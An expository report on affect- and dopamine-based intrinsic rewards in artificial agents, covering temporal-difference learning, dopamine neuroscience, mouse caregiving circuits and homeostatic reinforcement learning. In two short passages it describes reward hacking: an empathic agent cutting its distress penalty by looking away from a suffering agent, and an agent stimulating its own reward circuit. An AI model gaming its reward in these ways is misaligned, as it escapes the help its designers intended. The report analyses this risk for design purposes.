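# Affective and dopamine-like reward signals as intrinsic motivation in artificial agents

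## Reward, affect and empathy: the terms and the basic machinery

Affective and dopamine-like reward signals are numbers that an artificial agent computes from its own internal condition and then learns to maximise. The internal condition may be a simulated energy level, a predicted bodily reaction, a modelled emotion, or an estimate of how badly another agent is doing. Most artificial agents learn instead from signals such as a game score or a mark for finishing a task. Researchers began to put emotions into learning agents in the late 1990s, mostly hoping for faster learning or for robots whose condition people could read. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, found 52 papers of this kind. If an agent's reward can depend on its own hunger, it can also depend on somebody else's, so another hope is that such an agent might help others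 without an external reward for doing so.

### How a learning agent works

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program, or the program that controls a robot) learns by trial and error, without being shown the right action. It starts in some state, which is the information it has about its situation, and picks an action. The world moves to a new state, and a reward function turns what happened into a single number, the reward. The agent repeats this many thousands of times and gradually learns to choose actions that bring in more reward.

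Suppose a warehouse robot gets a reward of 1 for each parcel it delivers and −20 if its battery runs flat. Driving to the charger earns no reward, so a robot that considered only the next reward would have no reason to go there. Most reinforcement learning agents therefore also estimate a value function, V, which gives the total reward to expect from a state onwards. When the battery is low, the charger has a high value even though reaching it earns no reward. The designer supplies the reward function, but the agent has to learn the value function from experience.

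Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. The agent multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so that it tries to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value, but with γ = 0.9 it counts for almost nothing. So an agent that discounts steeply has little reason to give up food now to help a partner who may return the favour much later.

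### The prediction error

How does the agent learn V? It makes a prediction, takes a step, and checks the prediction against what it now knows. The difference is the reward prediction error, written δ (delta):

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(state)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received. If the outcome is better than the old estimate, δ is positive and the agent raises V for the state it has left. If the outcome is worse, δ is negative and the agent lowers V. The agent changes V by αδ, where α (alpha) is a learning rate between 0 and 1.

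To see how the error behaves, suppose a tone sounds, a reward of 1 arrives one step later, and the trial then ends. Let γ = 1 and α = 0.5, and let all values start at 0. Nothing warns the agent of the tone, so the value of the moment before it stays at 0.

| Trial | V(tone) beforehand | Error when the tone sounds | Error one step later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
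| Second | 0.5 | 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0 + 0.75 − 0 = 0.75 | 1 + 0 − 0.75 = 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| After many trials, reward withheld | 1 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

At first the error occurs when the reward arrives. With training it moves to the tone, the earliest sign of the reward, and the reward no longer produces an error. If the experimenter then withholds the reward, the error is −1 at the time the reward was due. Many dopamine neurons fire in roughly this pattern, which is why the formula is used in neuroscience as well as engineering.

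The formula trains an agent in the same way whether r is based on parcels, the agent's own battery level or another robot's distress. Whether the agent helps others therefore depends heavily on what its designer puts into r.

### Where rewards come from

The usual diagram of reinforcement learning puts the source of reward outside the agent. The environment sends the agent a state and a numerical reward, and the agent sends back an action. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) argue that this picture is seriously misleading about animals. Sugar becomes a reward only when something in an animal's nervous system responds to it as good. Reinforcement learning researchers call this evaluating part the critic. Singh and colleagues redraw the diagram so that the organism contains both the learner and an "internal environment" that includes the critic, while the outside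 world is separate. Every reward then comes from within the organism, whether the animal is eating or playing.

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by Singh, Barto and Chentanez, had already placed the critic inside the animal's head. A later survey, *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), distinguishes rewards, which are events in the environment, from reward signals, which are stimuli inside the agent.

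On this view, whether a reward is "external" or "internal" depends on where the designer draws the agent's boundary. The warehouse robot's penalty for a flat battery is external if the designer counts only the learning program as the agent, since the battery gauge is then part of the environment, but internal if the designer counts the whole machine. The size of the penalty and what the robot learns are the same in both cases. We can therefore predict very little about an agent's behavior just from the claim that it "generates its own rewards".

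Ott (2019), in *Questions to Guide the Future of Artificial Intelligence Research*, sees a sharp contrast between biological and machine rewards, with some justification. In an animal, learning changes how much dopamine a given stimulus will release next time. The designer of a game-playing program fixes the scoring before training starts, and the program cannot revise it. But these examples differ in whether the reward changes with learning, and an internally computed reward can either change or stay fixed.

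Singh and colleagues also separate an agent's reward from the purpose it serves, a distinction that bears more directly on helping than their first point. For animals, that purpose is fitness, meaning reproductive success. The best reward function, by their definition, is whichever one leads a learning agent to the highest average fitness across the environments it might meet, even if that function looks nothing like fitness.

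They tested this in a simulated world of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. An agent gained a point of fitness for every time step on which it was not hungry. Drinking earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. Rewarding the agent for fitness alone did poorly. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal, and 0.04 worked best on a scale where rewards ran from −1 to 1. Some reward functions rewarded quenched thirst so highly that the agent did not eat often enough.

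In another experiment the food was in boxes, and in one version it appeared only halfway through the agent's life. The best of some 54,000 reward functions penalized a hungry agent slightly less when a box was half open (−0.01) than it ordinarily did (−0.05). Agents with this reward learned to open boxes during the half of their lives without food, and they could exploit the food as soon as it arrived.

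These worlds are tiny, and the search could find a penalty for thirst only because the authors had let rewards depend on thirst. Still, the distinction between purpose and reward holds generally. Someone who wants a machine to help people must pick a reward that serves that purpose. The reward might be a measure of help given or something less direct, such as relief when another's distress falls. Either way, the machine will learn to get the reward, and it will serve the purpose only as far as the two coincide.

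### Intrinsic, extrinsic and curious

Psychologists call motivation intrinsic when a person does something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, warn against using the word as a synonym for "internal". In their example, a child who does homework to escape punishment has an external motive. A child who does it to get a dream job one day has an internal motive, but an extrinsic one, since the homework is only a means. A child who finds the problems fun is intrinsically motivated. Oudeyer and Kaplan tie the term to properties of information, such as novelty and surprise, regardless of what the information is about. They give looking for food to keep the body in balance as a typical case of motivation that is not intrinsic. Moerland and colleagues also class hunger and similar drives as extrinsic motivation.

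Researchers in computing use the term more loosely. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, calls a reward intrinsic if the agent can compute it from what it observes during its lifetime, without access to hidden facts about the environment. Taken literally, this definition would include a reward based on the agent's battery level, although the methods Belikov reviews concern information, skills and control. This report uses the broad sense, in which intrinsic motivation means learning from a reward that the agent computes from its own internal states, rather than from an outside task score. On a strict reading of Oudeyer and Kaplan, most such rewards would be internal and extrinsic. That reading is reasonable, but it would exclude hunger, pain and empathy, which are the rewards this report covers.

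Affective rewards also differ from curiosity rewards, which take up most of the computing literature on intrinsic motivation. A curious agent earns reward when an observation is new to it or changes its model of the world. This reward depends on the agent's history rather than on the content of what it observes, so the agent can earn it anywhere. An affective reward depends on whether something is good or bad for somebody. For example, an agent can earn it by eating only where there is food, and in many designs only while the agent is hungry. The difference matters a great deal for helping, because curiosity gives an agent no reason to prefer another's relief to another's distress. A curious agent may well earn more reward from seeing an unfamiliar injury than from seeing someone comforted in a familiar way.

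An intrinsic reward may be the agent's only learning signal or a bonus added to a task score (*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, 2022). Designers often combine the bonus and the task score in a weighted sum, with a coefficient between 0 and 1 that sets the balance, according to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). An agent given a small bonus for another's comfort may help only when helping loses it little task reward.

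### What "dopamine-like" can mean

Authors who call a signal dopamine-like may have any of three quite different things in mind.

One sense is the prediction error δ, the number that trains the agent. It is the sense most closely tied to brain recordings, but the least informative about what an agent will do, because every program that learns by the formula above has such a signal, including one that only plays backgammon.

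"Dopamine-like" can also describe a source of reward, as in the popular phrase "a dopamine hit". The designer adds a quantity to r and names it after the chemical. A reward differs from a prediction error. In the worked example, the reward is still worth 1 after training, but the error when it arrives is 0. If a designer used the error as the reward, the agent would get no reward for a perfectly predicted meal.

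The remaining sense is a signal that, like a brain chemical, spreads through the whole system and changes how it learns or acts. Moerland and colleagues trace much of this work to Kenji Doya. In the early 2000s, he proposed that four brain chemicals correspond to four quantities in reinforcement learning: dopamine to the prediction error, serotonin to the discount factor γ, acetylcholine to the learning rate α, and noradrenaline to a setting that controls how randomly the agent chooses actions. So if a global "dopamine level" makes an agent explore more, it has the role Doya gave to noradrenaline. Later engineers linked emotions to the same settings, but in different ways. Fear, for example, controls the learning rate in one system and the discount factor in another.

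Of these, only a source of reward directly changes what the agent is trying to get. A prediction error or a system-wide signal changes how quickly, boldly or patiently the agent pursues the rewards it already seeks. This can change the agent's behaviour a great deal and may make it more or less helpful, but it does not make another's welfare one of the agent's goals.

### Affect and the kinds of empathy

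Affect is a state with a good-or-bad quality, called valence, and an intensity, called arousal. Fear, for example, has negative valence and high arousal. These two dimensions are enough for most artificial agents, though they don't clearly separate some emotions, such as anger and disgust. Here, saying that an agent has an affective state means only that some variable in it plays this functional role. It doesn't imply that the agent feels anything.

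The names of the emotions also call for caution. Among the systems Moerland and colleagues survey, "fear" means pain in one, the worst value the agent has ever learned for a situation in another, and an anticipated negative prediction error in a third. One group named two internal nodes in a robot's controller "happy" and "fear" only after training it and seeing what the nodes responded to. In several systems, the emotion has no effect on learning or behaviour.

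An example helps distinguish the terms for responding to others. Robot A has a full battery, while Robot B has a nearly empty one and is flashing a warning light.

*Cognitive empathy* means representing another's internal state without being motivated by it. For example, robot A estimates that robot B has 5% of its charge left, but A's reward does not depend on B's charge. A could use the estimate to rescue B or to pick the best moment to take B's parcels.

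*Affective empathy* means that the other's state changes one's own internal state or reward. When B's charge falls, so does A's reward.

*Emotional contagion* is a simple form of affective empathy in which one agent takes on another's state without registering whose it is. The flashing light sets off A's own low-battery alarm, and A may then drive itself to the charger.

*Sympathy* is concern for another's welfare without copying their state. When B's battery is flat, A does not enter a matching state, but A's reward rises when B recovers. In an artificial agent, this also counts as affective empathy in the broad sense above, because B's state alters A's reward.

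*Prosocial behaviour* is behaviour that benefits another, whatever its cause. If A shares its charge, that is prosocial even if A is following a fixed rule or collecting a task score for each rescue.

Helping is therefore poor evidence of empathy, and empathy of any kind does not guarantee help. For all these designs, testing whether a reward built from affect makes an agent help others requires a comparison with the same agent without that reward, because many other things can produce help. It is harder to establish whether the agent will keep helping. An agent that loses reward whenever it registers another's distress can recover the loss by relieving the distress, but also by turning its sensors away or moving to where it cannot see the other. Such avoidance would be reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way the designer did not intend, and ordinary reinforcement learning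 will tend to find it if it takes less effort than helping.

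## What experiments on brains show about dopamine, drives and helping

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) argued in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* that dopamine neurons signal the prediction error δ. Their account describes many recordings well. But a prediction error can only train an animal to pursue what it already finds rewarding, so researchers have to look elsewhere in the brain to explain why animals help each other.

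### Recordings from monkeys

Most of the dopamine neurons involved sit in two small regions of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area (VTA) and the substantia nigra. Their fibres run to regions involved in motivation and action, including the nucleus accumbens. By the 1990s, researchers had linked these neurons to reward. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong dopamine's effects, and rats will press a bar to stimulate the pathway electrically, often choosing this over food or sex. Animals on dopamine-blocking drugs are slower to learn to press a bar for food. These findings don't show what a burst of firing in these neurons signals at the moment it happens.

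Schultz's laboratory recorded single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys. In one task, a small light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, the burst followed the light and the juice no longer produced one. If a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing dropped below its resting rate when the juice was due, more than a second after the light, although no signal marked that time. Juice that came half a second early or late set off a burst again. Between 55% and 80% of dopamine neurons showed these responses.

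The prediction-error account also explains a result from animal training. Rats first learn that a light comes before food, and the experimenter then adds a sound to the light. The rats learn nothing about the sound, even though food follows the pair every time. The light already predicts the food, so δ is 0 and there is no error to learn from.

Individual dopamine neurons match reward prediction errors less closely than their average does. In *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus*, a study of rats, 13 of 44 neurons responded significantly to an unexpected reward and 7 to the omission of an expected one, although the average across the neurons moved in the predicted direction both times. A neuron also cannot fire less than zero times a second, so its firing rate has less room to fall after a bad surprise than to rise after a good one, according to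 the review *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*. Artificial agents do not have this limit.

Schultz and colleagues pointed out that the dopamine neurons they describe fire in the same way for a morsel of apple and a drop of juice. The firing indicates that something went better than expected, but not what. An animal that learned from this signal alone might approach food when it was thirsty, so other parts of the brain must keep track of which need an event has met. An artificial agent with one reward for its own comfort and another for a companion's comfort has the same problem if it adds them into one total before learning.

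### Novel cues and neutral events

Dopamine neurons also respond to things that are not rewards. Schultz and colleagues had noticed bursts when something new caught a monkey's attention, usually only the first few times it was presented. In *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition*, Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues (2022) found that novel cues with no reward attached release dopamine in mice, and that the response fades to baseline with repetition. The simple formula would predict no response to a new cue, because the error is 0 when the cue brings no reward and the animal has no reason yet to expect one. Curiosity and bodily need both affect dopamine in the brain, whereas engineers usually treat them as separate sources of reward.

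Animals may also use the dopamine signal to learn more than how good things are. In backward conditioning, the cue follows the reward. Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, inhibited VTA dopamine neurons at the transition from reward to cue. This prevented the animals from learning about the cue, including its link to that particular reward. Seitz and colleagues conclude that dopamine errors act as a general teaching signal and do not specifically signal value. In the standard formula, by contrast, δ only raises or lowers an estimate of future reward.

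In some tasks, dopamine climbs steadily as an animal gets closer to a reward, instead of coming in short bursts. During conditioning, these ramps appear only when the gap between trials is short compared with the trial itself. Some theorists interpret a ramp as the value of the animal's current situation. Others interpret it as a series of small prediction errors, or as a measure of how much the animal's own actions cause the reward.

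### Wanting and liking

In the 1990s, the psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson did much to undermine the idea, common in popular accounts, that dopamine is the brain's pleasure chemical. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain would not feed themselves and would have starved without help. But when an experimenter put sugar water in their mouths, they made the same facial movements as healthy rats. Berridge and Robinson concluded that the animals still "liked" the sugar but no longer "wanted" it, in the sense of being willing to work for it.

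In *Mesolimbic dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but not reward retrieval*, Halbout, Marshall and colleagues (2019) found that rats depend on mesolimbic dopamine pathways to seek a reward in response to a cue, but not to collect it.

The textbook learning agent has no counterpart to this split. If an engineer switches off δ in a trained agent, the agent stops learning but keeps doing what it has already learned, whereas a rat without dopamine stops working for food that it has eaten all its life. So dopamine seems to supply some of the drive to act as well as a learning signal. Schultz and colleagues allowed for this by proposing that the signal influences the choice of action directly as well as changing the connections between neurons.

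Evidence that a brain region responds when another individual is better off does not show that the region motivates helping. An animal might respond positively to a companion's recovery without making any effort to bring it about.

### A rival theory

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) challenges the prediction-error account more radically. On that account, an animal learns how much reward to expect after a cue such as a tone. Jeong and colleagues propose that a reward instead prompts the animal to look back and learn whether the tone came before it. The two kinds of learning can give very different results. If a tone comes before every reward but also sounds many times with no reward after it, the tone is a poor predictor of reward, even though every reward follows a tone. They propose that dopamine conveys whether an event is a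 likely cause of something that matters to the animal.

An experiment on the timing of rewards supported the theory. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained two groups of 19 thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a brief tone. One group waited 60 seconds between trials and the other waited 600. If mice learn a fixed amount from each pairing of tone and reward, both groups should need about the same number of pairings to learn the association.

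| | 60 seconds between trials | 600 seconds between trials |
|---|---|---|
| Pairings per day | 50 | 6 |
| Pairings before the mice licked in anticipation | 94 | 8.8 |
| Pairings before the tone released dopamine | 36 | 3.6 |

The widely spaced mice learned about ten times as much from each pairing. Both groups therefore needed roughly the same total training time, about an hour and a half, even though the widely spaced mice received only a tenth as many rewards. The same rule held when the team compared gaps of 30 and 300 seconds, and when it replaced the reward with an electric shock and made one gap three times as long as the other.

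The backward-looking theory predicts this because it ties the span over which an animal remembers possible causes to the usual interval between rewards. A prediction-error model would give the same result if its learning rate α were made proportional to that interval, so the experiment does not rule out prediction errors. But it does show that the usual model, in which α is a free parameter, leaves out a strong regularity in how mice learn.

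The dispute is still going on. Qian and colleagues gave animals extra rewards, which weakens their response to the original cue. The response weakened more when the extra rewards came without warning than when a different cue signaled them, which they took as evidence for forward prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* counters that animals may treat the two cues as the same, so every reward still follows "a cue" and the old association survives. Both sides can therefore account for the main result.

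In one theory the animal predicts reward, and in the rival theory it looks for the causes of reward. Neither explains why the event was rewarding in the first place, an omission that matters to anyone designing a machine.

### Where the value comes from

Schultz and colleagues acknowledged this gap when they listed what a nervous system would need to compute δ: a measure of the reward r, a signal for the change in predicted reward, a place to add the two, and a route for sending the result to the regions that make the predictions. Their model assumes that information about r reaches the VTA from elsewhere. This input is necessary because every prediction is 0 at the start of training, so only r can produce an error. An agent without a reward function would therefore learn nothing, even if it computed prediction errors perfectly.

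Some of these inputs may come from the hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain that helps control appetite and sex drive. It contains the medial preoptic area (MPOA), which Scientific American describes as a command center for parenting in mice. A fairly small number of MPOA neurons receive sensory information from all over the brain and coordinate the animal's response to its young.

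Some of these cells connect directly to the dopamine system. *A prolactin-receptive neural circuit drives maternal interactions with pups in mice* (2026) identifies a projection from the MPOA to the VTA that responds to prolactin, a hormone that mothers need for the onset of maternal behaviour. Prolactin can therefore act on a pathway that reaches the dopamine neurons, which could be one way pups come to matter more to a mouse after she gives birth. Researchers have not shown that this pathway carries the r in the formula. It could instead raise the mother's readiness to act or direct her attention to the pups.

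### Mice that groom stressed companions

If care for the young has its own access to the dopamine system, care for other adults might use it too. Fangmiao Sun, Weizhe Hong and colleagues tested this idea in a 2026 paper in *Nature*, *Shared neural substrates of prosocial and parenting behaviors*. They studied allogrooming, in which one mouse grooms another. Mice groom an unstressed companion only occasionally, but they groom a stressed one sooner and for longer. In an earlier paper from Hong's laboratory, *Neural control of affiliative touch in prosocial interaction* (2021), Wu, Dang and colleagues used 15 male mice in each group for their first comparisons.

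Mice that spent more time caring for pups also spent more time comforting stressed adults, according to UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others*. General sociability did not explain the link. The researchers then recorded neural activity and found that particular neurons in the medial preoptic area (MPOA) became active when a mouse met a stressed adult.

Activity during a behaviour does not show that the neurons cause it, so the team next silenced the neurons that had become active while a mouse was with pups. The mouse then did less to help stressed adults. Since the researchers had selected these neurons for their part in parenting, this is good evidence that the two kinds of care rely on some of the same neurons. In an abstract describing the work, Sun reports that caring for pups and grooming adults activate only partly overlapping sets of MPOA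 neurons.

The team also traced a pathway from the MPOA to the VTA and could increase or decrease both behaviours by manipulating it. Parenting and comforting each released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, and Sun adds that both behaviours require this release. Neither account gives the size of these effects, so "less helping" might mean a modest change or a near-total loss.

UCLA Health says the dopamine release suggests that helping others is intrinsically rewarding. That is reasonable, but the release alone does not establish it, because dopamine also responds to novel cues and supports both the effort to reach a goal and learning from the result. The finding that the behaviours require dopamine is equally consistent with helping being rewarding and with mice needing dopamine to start any action.

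The MPOA is only part of the explanation. Having received comfort also affects how a mouse later grooms others. *Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice* compared mice that had gone through stress alone with stressed mice whose partners had groomed them. The groomed mice had more active cells in a part of the thalamus that processes touch, but not in the MPOA.

### Sharing a companion's stress

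Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied why a mouse approaches a distressed companion when it could move away, using mostly males, in *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*. They injected one mouse with melittin, the main pain-producing substance in bee venom, in the back of the neck, where it could not reach, and put it with a cagemate. The cagemate groomed the injured mouse and licked the injection site. Grooming made up 72% of this care and licking 28%.

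A series of controls tied the care to the injured mouse's pain and to the helper's own stress:

- A local anaesthetic given with the venom reduced the care, so the helpers were responding to pain and not just to an injection.
- Helpers behind a transparent divider, who could see, hear and smell the injured mouse but not touch it, had higher levels of the stress hormone corticosterone than helpers with free access.
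- A drug that blocks the start of the stress response made helpers groom and lick less.
- Care tailed off after about five minutes, but a helper that then met a second injured cagemate gave it just as much. Tiredness therefore does not explain the decline.

Affective empathy seems to motivate the helping, since helpers help less when their own stress is damped. Helpers that groomed and licked more ended with less stress hormone, as did the mice they cared for. This is only a correlation, and calmer mice may simply groom more.

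Mice given a choice of two companions spent more time near the one in pain. But mice bred without a certain receptor for the hormone vasopressin avoided the injured animal, shared less of its stress and groomed it less, although their general sociability was normal. Neurons in the hypothalamus supply vasopressin to these receptors in the central amygdala, a region that processes emotion. *A vasopressin gate transforms social distress into caregiving* (Fadok, 2026), a commentary on the work, treats this connection as a gate between shared distress and care. So a mouse can register another's pain and still avoid it, and an additional mechanism seems to make approach more likely. An artificial agent that only loses reward when another suffers lacks such a mechanism unless its designer adds one.

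The circuit continues from the amygdala to the VTA. Sun's group traced a different route to the same dopamine region. When Geng and colleagues silenced the fibres running from the amygdala to the VTA, mice took longer to begin grooming and did less of it. When they activated the fibres, mice immediately groomed their companions, including those with nothing wrong with them. Mice also came to prefer a chamber in which the experimenters activated the fibres. This preference is better evidence of reward than dopamine release is, because the mice returned to the place where they had received the stimulation. It shows that stimulating the circuit is rewarding, which makes it more plausible that grooming is rewarding too, but does not prove it.

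The researchers also put a helper behind a divider from an injured companion and activated the same fibres. The helper's stress hormone stayed near its ordinary level although it had not touched the other mouse, so the stimulation had relieved the helper without helping the injured animal. Mice cannot normally stimulate their own fibres this way, but an artificial agent that copied this design and could do the equivalent would have another route to reward hacking.

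The experiments also show that helping in animals depends on more than reward. Mice with the amygdala neurons switched on made rhythmic licking movements even when no companion was present, so the circuit evidently controls the movements of care as well as the motivation for it. Other kinds of help also seem to be built in. Sun's abstract describes mice that notice an unresponsive companion and direct rescue actions at its head. A machine with a similar reward signal would have none of these actions built in, so these experiments give little reason to expect that the signal would make it helpful.

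These experiments also do not show that mice feel compassion. A mouse may groom another because grooming soothes the groomer. Geng and colleagues call the behaviour "caregiving-like" and urge caution in applying the findings to people. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed that broadly similar circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem underlie human compassion, but nobody has traced such a circuit in people.

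### People learning on another's behalf

Mice groom each other without training, whereas researchers studying humans have mostly tested whether people learn an arbitrary action as readily when the reward goes to somebody else. In the usual task, participants choose between two abstract symbols, one rewarded 75% of the time and the other 25%, and learn by trial and error which is better. In some rounds they earn points for themselves, in others for an anonymous stranger, and in others for nobody. Researchers then fit a learning model to the choices and estimate a separate learning rate α for each recipient.

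Most studies with this task have found that people learn better for themselves than for others. *l-DOPA and oxytocin influence the neurocomputational mechanisms of self-benefitting and prosocial reinforcement* (Jansen, Lockwood and colleagues, 2023) instead reports higher learning rates for the stranger. The participants were 30 healthy men in the Netherlands, aged 18 to 35, who made 144 choices in each of three sessions. The statistical evidence for a difference was strong, at about 42 to 1, but the gap was only 0.0038 on a scale from 0 to 1. The men did about equally well in the task for both recipients.

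Jansen and colleagues suggest that the pandemic, then under way, may have made people feel closer to strangers. They also mention cultural differences, since most earlier studies took place in Britain. Whatever the reason, a bias towards oneself does not seem to be a fixed property of human learning.

The study's main purpose was to test the effects of L-DOPA, which the body turns into dopamine, and the hormone oxytocin. Each man took both drugs and a placebo, one before each session and at least a week apart, so the researchers could compare him with himself. Neither he nor the experimenters knew which one he had taken. Neither drug changed learning rates for any recipient, and the statistical analysis gave moderate evidence of no effect.

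In the brain scans, however, activity in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, followed the men's prediction errors only after the placebo. It did not do so after L-DOPA or oxytocin, no matter who was due to get the points. The researchers had expected L-DOPA to strengthen the signal. The drug may have dampened the bursts of dopamine by raising its background level, but the scans cannot confirm this because they measure blood oxygen, not dopamine.

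These results fit poorly with simple accounts of dopamine's role in learning, because the supposed teaching signal weakened but the men learned just as well. Oxytocin affected error signals for oneself and for the stranger differently in three other brain regions, including the insula, but learning again did not change.

This task also tests an undemanding kind of kindness, because each round paid only one recipient and a man gave up nothing of his own by earning points for the stranger. Experiments in which the participant's interests conflict with another person's are more informative about helping. Jansen and colleagues review several, and the results give no sign that more dopamine makes people kinder in general. L-DOPA made men more selfish in a bargaining game. In another study, it weakened people's usual preference for being harmed themselves over harming someone else. A dopamine-blocking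 drug made women less generous and men less selfish.

People can also learn from others to be more or less affected by someone's pain. In *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2024), women watched videos of a person receiving painful electric shocks and saw another viewer's ratings of how bad it felt to watch. These ratings were always higher than the participant's own earlier ones for 26 women and always lower for another 26. The women's own ratings moved towards those they saw, and the change carried over to victims they had not seen before. A learning model with prediction errors fitted this change, but the errors concerned the other viewer's reaction, and no reward was involved.

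In the first group, the time participants said they would give to help the victim rose from 20.8 to 26.1 minutes. These figures are stated intentions, not time spent helping. The women in the second group reported less distress over the person in pain, but the time they offered went from 24.7 to 26.5 minutes, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

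## Single-agent experiments: rewards made from needs, body signals and emotions

Brain circuits that monitor the body seem to supply at least part of an animal's reward, and some engineers have copied this by computing an artificial agent's reward from a simulated need such as hunger. Others compute it from an estimate of how a person's pulse or facial expression would change, or from a modelled emotion.

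These experiments can show whether an affective reward trains the behaviour its designer wanted, and whether a more ordinary reward would have done as well. Because the agents act alone, the experiments cannot test whether such a reward makes an agent help anyone. But any faults in a reward based on the agent's own hunger would also appear in one based on somebody else's hunger.

### Reward as the relief of a need

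In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull made drive reduction the leading theory of motivation. It held that an animal's body drifts from its ideal condition and the animal learns whatever brings it back. The theory later drew heavy criticism, partly because it could not explain why animals eat or drink before they need to. The computational neuroscientists Keramati and Gutkin expressed it mathematically and combined it with reinforcement learning in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), then worked out the consequences in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014).

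They describe a body by a few variables, such as blood sugar and temperature, each with a set point. The homeostatic drive D is a number that measures how far the body is from its set points. An event earns reward to the extent that it reduces D:

r = β(D now − D next)

Here β (beta) is a positive number that sets the scale. Suppose the agent has one need, s, which is 0 at the set point and negative when the agent is short of food. Let D = s² and β = 100, and let each piece of food raise s by 0.1.

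| s before eating | D before | D after | Reward for eating |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 9 |
| −0.3 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 5 |
| −0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | −1 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.09 | −5 |

Food gives the agent a reward of 9 when it is hungry and −1 when it has just eaten enough, so it needs no separate rule for when to stop eating. With a fixed reward of 9 per piece, it would keep eating as long as there was food.

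When the agent gets hungry again and s drifts back from −0.4 to −0.5, it loses exactly the 9 points it gained by eating. It therefore cannot build up reward by repeatedly starving itself and then eating. With discounting, doing so leaves it with a net loss, because the gain comes after the loss and is discounted more.

### Why maximising this reward keeps the body stable

Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximises this reward also keeps its needs as close as possible to their set points. The proof is short. Write D₀ for the drive at the start, D₁ for the drive one step later, and so on. The discounted total of all rewards is

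β[(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …]

Every drive after the first appears twice, once with a minus sign and once, a step later, with a plus sign and an extra factor of γ. Collecting the terms gives

β[D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)]

The agent cannot change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive when γ is below 1, so the agent can raise the total only by lowering the discounted sum of later drives.

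As a numerical check, suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent starts at D₀ = 0.25. If it satisfies its need at once and stays satisfied, it earns 25. If it waits one step, it earns 25 × 0.9 = 22.5, which matches the formula, 100 × (0.25 − 0.1 × 0.25). With γ = 1, both plans would earn 25, and the agent would have no reason to hurry. It could even let its body reach a dangerous state without losing reward, as long as it recovered by the end.

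Keramati and Gutkin take this to explain why animals discount future rewards at all. This explanation is weaker than it looks, because the need for discounting comes from rewarding the agent for changes in D. An agent that lost D points at every step would have a reason to eat promptly even with γ = 1.

The published proof compares paths that end at the set point, but training episodes often stop somewhere else. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) gives the version for episodes of a fixed length. In this version, the factor 1 − γ does not apply to the last drive in the episode, so with γ = 0.99 that drive counts about 99 times as much as the one a step earlier. An agent trained in short episodes therefore has a much stronger incentive to be satisfied at the end than along the way.

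The journal eLife published its reviews of the 2014 paper. One reviewer, who proposed the rival free energy principle, found the idea of applying reinforcement learning to homeostasis "a little self-evident" and thought the deeper challenge was to explain why homeostasis should require optimal control in the first place. That seems fair, since the theorem that reward-seeking lowers D is unsurprising once reward is defined as a fall in D. The behaviours that follow from the shape of D are the more useful part of the theory.

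### Risk, foresight and taste

With several needs, Keramati and Gutkin raise each deviation to a power n, add the results, and take the m-th root. If n = 4, m = 2 and the agent is hungry but not thirsty, this reduces to the s² in the table, and food at s = −0.5 earns 9. If its thirst has also reached 0.8, the same food earns only about 2.7. A severe need therefore reduces the reward for meeting the others, which fits experiments in which calcium-deprived animals lose their appetite for phosphorus and hungry animals lose interest in sex. A designer can avoid this by adding the squares instead, so that food earns 9 however thirsty the agent is.

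The curve of D also makes the agent avoid risk. At s = −0.5, a certain 0.2 of food gives a reward of 16. An even chance of 0.4 or nothing provides the same amount of food on average, but the reward is either 24 or 0, which averages 12. In a simulation with two compartments that offered equal food on average, the agent learned to prefer the one with the steadier supply.

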